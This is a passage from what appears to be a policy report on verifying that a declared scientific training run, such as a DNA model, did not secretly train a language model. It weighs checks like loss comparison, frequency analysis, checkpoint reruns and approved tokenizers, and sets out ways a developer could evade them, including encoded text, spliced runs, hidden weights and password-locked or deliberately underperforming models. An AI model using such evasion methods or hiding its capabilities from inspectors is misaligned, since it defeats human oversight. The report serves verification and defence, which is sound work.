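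Comparison with another model can distinguish repetitive DNA from encoded English. Baker and colleagues suggest running a reference model with a known training history on the declared data, since its accuracy indicates how closely the data resembles what it was trained on. A reference model trained only on public genomes would predict TTAGGG repeats about as well as the declared model does, because the pattern is visible in the sample itself. It would do much worse on encoded English, which is highly predictable only to a model that has learned English in that code. Samples that the declared model predicts far better than the reference model are therefore the ones to investigate.

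Frequency analysis, a codebreaking technique, may also help. Baker and colleagues propose using it to check whether tokens occur as often as they should in the declared kind of data. In the standard computer encoding, every unaccented letter starts with the same two bits, so a simple code that turned English into DNA letters, two bits at a time, would put the same DNA letter at every fourth position about four times out of five. Genes have a pattern of three instead, because three DNA letters specify one amino acid. A more elaborate code would hide the pattern of four from simple counts, but a model that had learned the code would still give the encoded text a low score.

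The loss in the developer's logs may not weight all the data equally. When Brixi and colleagues trained Evo 2, they counted errors in repetitive DNA at a tenth of the normal weight so that the model would not concentrate on repeats. This is sensible for genomes, but the logged loss then hardly reflects the most predictable part of the data, so an inspector should recalculate the scores with equal weights.

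### Can a code look like DNA and still be learnable?

A developer who knew about the loss check would want encoded text to score about 1.9 bits per base. If English carries 1 bit per character, text encoded with k bases per character scores 1/k bits per base, so k would have to be about 0.53. Each base would then encode nearly two characters, which requires compressing the text almost as far as possible. Lester and colleagues found that language models hardly learn from text compressed that far.

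Mixing random letters into the text would also raise the average, but it would take too much compute to be practical. Reaching 1.9 bits would take about 66 random letters for every character of English. Counting symbols as before, a run of 2.25 × 10²⁴ FLOP would then process only as much English text as a word-piece run of 8 × 10²¹ FLOP, and openly doing the smaller run would be simpler.

The loss check is therefore hard to defeat, although a developer might evade it with text compressed in equal blocks. Nobody seems to have measured how the loss on such text compares with the loss on real genomes. The inspector also needs the right data. If the developer leaves the encoded text out of the declared collection, every sample will look normal.

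### What good performance can and cannot prove

An inspector can test the model on fresh data that they choose from the declared domain. If a supposed genome model scores 1.99 bits per base on newly sequenced bacteria, where uniform guessing would score 2, it has learned almost nothing about them, and its developer should have to explain what the computation was for.

A good score proves that the model learned the domain but doesn't rule out other training, since some scientific models that score well have cores trained on language.

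Diverting a large part of a training run leaves the model with less training on its declared data. Harack and colleagues propose small experiments on known data to estimate how a secret training method improves with scale. They want to catch developers who make a model look weaker than it is, but the same estimate would show how well a scientific model should perform given its declared computation. A model that falls far below that level might have spent much of its training on something else.

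This would work better in some fields than others. For bacterial DNA, the best compression programs beat blind guessing by only about 0.1 bits, so a small shortfall would be hard to see. Baker and colleagues warn that such scaling trends are imprecise and may hold only within a limited range.

Asking the model questions in English is even less conclusive. Suppose its core was trained on English text with each byte encoded as a block of four DNA letters. There are 256 such blocks, and about 10⁵⁰⁷ ways to match them with the 256 byte values. If an inspector types "What is the capital of France?" without encoding it, the tokenizer will reject the question or turn it into symbols that the core was never trained on. The model will respond with nonsense whether or not it has learned the answer.

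Harack and colleagues point out that tests of ability set only a lower limit on what a model can do. They discuss models whose abilities appear only after someone supplies a password. An encoding that testers don't know conceals abilities in much the same way, even if the developer chose it only to satisfy a rule about vocabularies.

The inspector might learn more by letting the model generate sequences without a prompt. A next-token model should then produce each kind of sequence about as often as it appeared in training. If one training document in twenty was encoded text, roughly one output in twenty should be too, and the inspector could apply the loss and frequency checks to those outputs without knowing the code. Further training could suppress this behaviour, so finding no text in the outputs would be weak evidence that the model wasn't trained on any.

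### Rerunning the training

A more direct approach is to check how the developer made the model. Baker and colleagues describe methods for repeating randomly chosen parts of a training run, building on earlier research. Applied to an exempt run, the procedure might look like this:

1. Before training, the inspector and the developer generate random numbers together. These set the starting weights and the order of the data.
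2. The developer saves checkpoints throughout the run.
3. The inspector picks pairs of neighbouring checkpoints at random and obtains the raw data for the stretch between them, such as genome files.
4. The inspector's own software converts the raw data into tokens, and the declared program trains the earlier checkpoint on them.
5. The inspector compares the result with the later checkpoint, allowing for the small random differences between chips.

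Starting training from random weights that the inspector helped to choose would expose a core taken from a secret language model, because the core's weights would not agree with those starting values. Tests of shared origin would miss such a core. Harack and colleagues similarly suggest requiring a verifiable source of randomness for the initial weights of any model that a developer declares as new.

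Controlling the input pipeline during the rerun helps expose other false declarations. The rerun will produce different weights from the declared ones if the developer trained on word pieces and later fitted a DNA vocabulary, or if the original run included large amounts of undeclared text.

The developer might still cheat through the code. Baker and colleagues give the example of a "training" program that copies finished weights hidden inside it into the model instead of learning from the data. They would require developers to divide their code into standard parts, with separate functions for calculating the loss, calculating the gradient and updating the weights. The inspector can then replace the gradient function with a trusted version and restrict what the others can do, which leaves far fewer ways to cheat.

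If 5% of the stretches between checkpoints are false, an inspector needs to rerun 59 stretches chosen at random for a 95% chance of hitting a false one. A dishonest developer might also join parts of two runs, and random reruns would probably miss the few places where they meet. Baker and colleagues therefore recommend low-compute tests on every stretch, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights and checking that each checkpoint shows memorization of the data it was just trained on.

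Even if repeating the training reproduces the weights exactly, this proves only that the declared data produced the declared model. If the "genome" files contain English text encoded in the four DNA letters, they will pass through the inspector's tokenizer without an error, and training on them will still produce identical weights.

The data therefore needs its own check. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers show where a random sample of it came from, for example by giving its position in a large public collection. An inspector could then fetch the same genomes independently. Because someone could have planted a message in the collection beforehand, Baker and colleagues also consider accepting only collections old enough to make this impractical, although that would exclude the newest data.

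Harack and colleagues propose testing the data and the program separately. The inspector trains a known public program on a random part of the declared data to check the data, or trains the developer's secret program on known public data to check that the program does what it should. For example, a small genome model trained on the declared data should predict DNA from new bacteria about as well as one trained on the same amount of comparable public DNA. Both tests reveal less than full access would, since the inspector never needs to combine the secret program with the secret data.

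Harack and colleagues point out that checks after training can be the most thorough, but by then the developer may already have the forbidden model. Checks during training can stop a run, but they have to be quick and automatic. The loss check is well suited to use during training because the training program already calculates the probabilities it needs. An inspector who controls the live input pipeline could record the scores as the data passes through.

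### What the verification studies leave out

These proposals are not ready for use. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that partial reruns were one to five years away, but thought reruns could eventually confirm practically every property of a training run, including its architecture and data. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules about data centre computations today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the technical methods until research progresses substantially.

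None of the three studies appears to treat the interface signature as evidence in its own right. Baker and colleagues come closest with their frequency analysis of tokens. They also warn that developers may disguise biological sequences to hide a model's purpose, the reverse of hiding English in DNA. Harack and colleagues would require strict declarations linking the types of training data to a system's uses, and would treat a mismatch as an immediate cause for alarm. A vocabulary that doesn't fit the declared domain would be an obvious mismatch, but they don't develop the idea.

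This is understandable, because the studies aim at methods that would work against a determined state. An inspector who can rerun the training has little need to guess from the vocabulary what the model was trained on. But reruns require code, data and secure facilities that may not exist for years. Scher and Thiergart observe that access can make up for missing technology, since inspectors could read the code. Until reruns are possible, a vocabulary is one of the least sensitive things a developer can show inspectors. Energy records, interviews with staff and commitments that fix the data in advance could provide further evidence.

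### Approved tokenizers and input formats

A regulator could also restrict the interface before training starts. The MIRI draft already has a suitable instrument in its AI Technique Whitelist, which lists the only methods that training runs above 10²² FLOP may use. The draft counts "tokenizer methods" among the methods behind the most advanced models, so approving particular tokenizers and input formats for each scientific field would be a small step. A genome developer might choose between single letters and six-letter words, and a weather developer might use named variables on a standard grid. Software could compare the developer's files with the approved copies in seconds.

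The rule would mainly help by making a mismatch much harder to excuse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of honest developers and 10% of false declarers would use an unusual text vocabulary. Finding one gives a likelihood ratio of 0.2, which reduces odds of 9 to 1 in favour of the declaration to just under 2 to 1. If the rule cuts the honest share to 0.1%, because honest developers now ask first, the ratio falls to 0.01 and the odds become 11 to 1 against. The rule would also end the ambiguity of byte-level models, so nobody could cite Evo 2 as a precedent for a DNA model that accepts any text.

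The approval requirement would also have burdened Evo 2's developers, who would have needed either permission to use the taxonomic tags or a separate input for them, as in ESM3. Huang and colleagues' DNA tokenizer, which keeps more binding sequences whole, would have needed approval before anyone could use it in a large run. The draft lets its technical body approve small changes in advance, which would reduce delays for minor variations but not for new designs.

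A list of approved tokenizers would not by itself stop re-encoding, because English text encoded in the four DNA letters is valid input for a DNA tokenizer. The rule would have to cover the whole route from the original files to the model. An approved pipeline could accept only sequences that match a public archive, plus a limited share of private data that had passed the loss and frequency checks. Drug companies would object, because their private data is often why they train their own models.

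An input format could also include random changes that are harmless to scientific data but disrupt language. For example, DNA has two strands, and switching to the other one reverses the sequence and exchanges A with T and C with G. Many genome models already train on both strands. If the pipeline chose a strand at random for every sample, English encoded as DNA would be backwards half of the time, and the model would have to learn it in both directions. AlphaFold 3's random rotations might play a similar role for molecules. Such changes would make hidden language training harder but would not prevent it, and they are untested as a safeguard.

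### Illustrative calculation: one signature, two opponents

The probabilities in this example are invented. A developer declares a training run on DNA, and the inspector starts with odds of 9 to 1 that the declaration is true. The inspector considers two ways it could be false. A careless company may have trained a language model and hope that nobody looks closely, or a determined state may have read the inspection rules and prepared for them. The table shows how likely the company and the state would be to pass each check after passing the earlier ones.

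| Check passed | Honest | Careless company | Determined state | Odds if the alternative is the company | Odds if the alternative is the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer files contain only DNA symbols | 95% | 5% | 95% | 171 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Weights show nothing suspicious | 90% | 30% | 90% | 513 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| Scores on genomes and declared data look normal | 90% | 20% | 75% | About 2,300 to 1 | About 11 to 1 |
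| Rerun through the inspector's pipeline matches | 90% | 10% | 30% | About 21,000 to 1 | About 32 to 1 |

Finding a DNA-only vocabulary in the tokenizer file multiplies the odds that a declaration is honest by 19 if the alternative is a careless company, but by 1 if it is a determined state. Careless companies rarely have such a vocabulary, so finding one nearly rules them out. A determined state would have one as often as an honest laboratory does, so the inspector learns nothing from it. Only the loss check and the rerun change the odds when the alternative is a state, and the rerun accounts for most of the change.

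Failures are uneven in the same way. In this example, an honest laboratory fails the rerun 10% of the time, perhaps because its chips don't reproduce results exactly, while the state fails 70% of the time. A failure at that point would reduce the odds from about 11:1 to about 3:2. Those odds are far too close to justify a penalty, but they would be a good reason to follow the escalation that Baker and colleagues outline, from a request for clarification to a closer investigation.

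In practice the inspector may not know which kind of false declarer to expect. If half were careless companies and half were determined states, a DNA-only vocabulary would raise the odds to only 17 to 1. Of the false declarers who passed this check, 19 out of 20 would be determined states, and checking the vocabulary again would not help find them.
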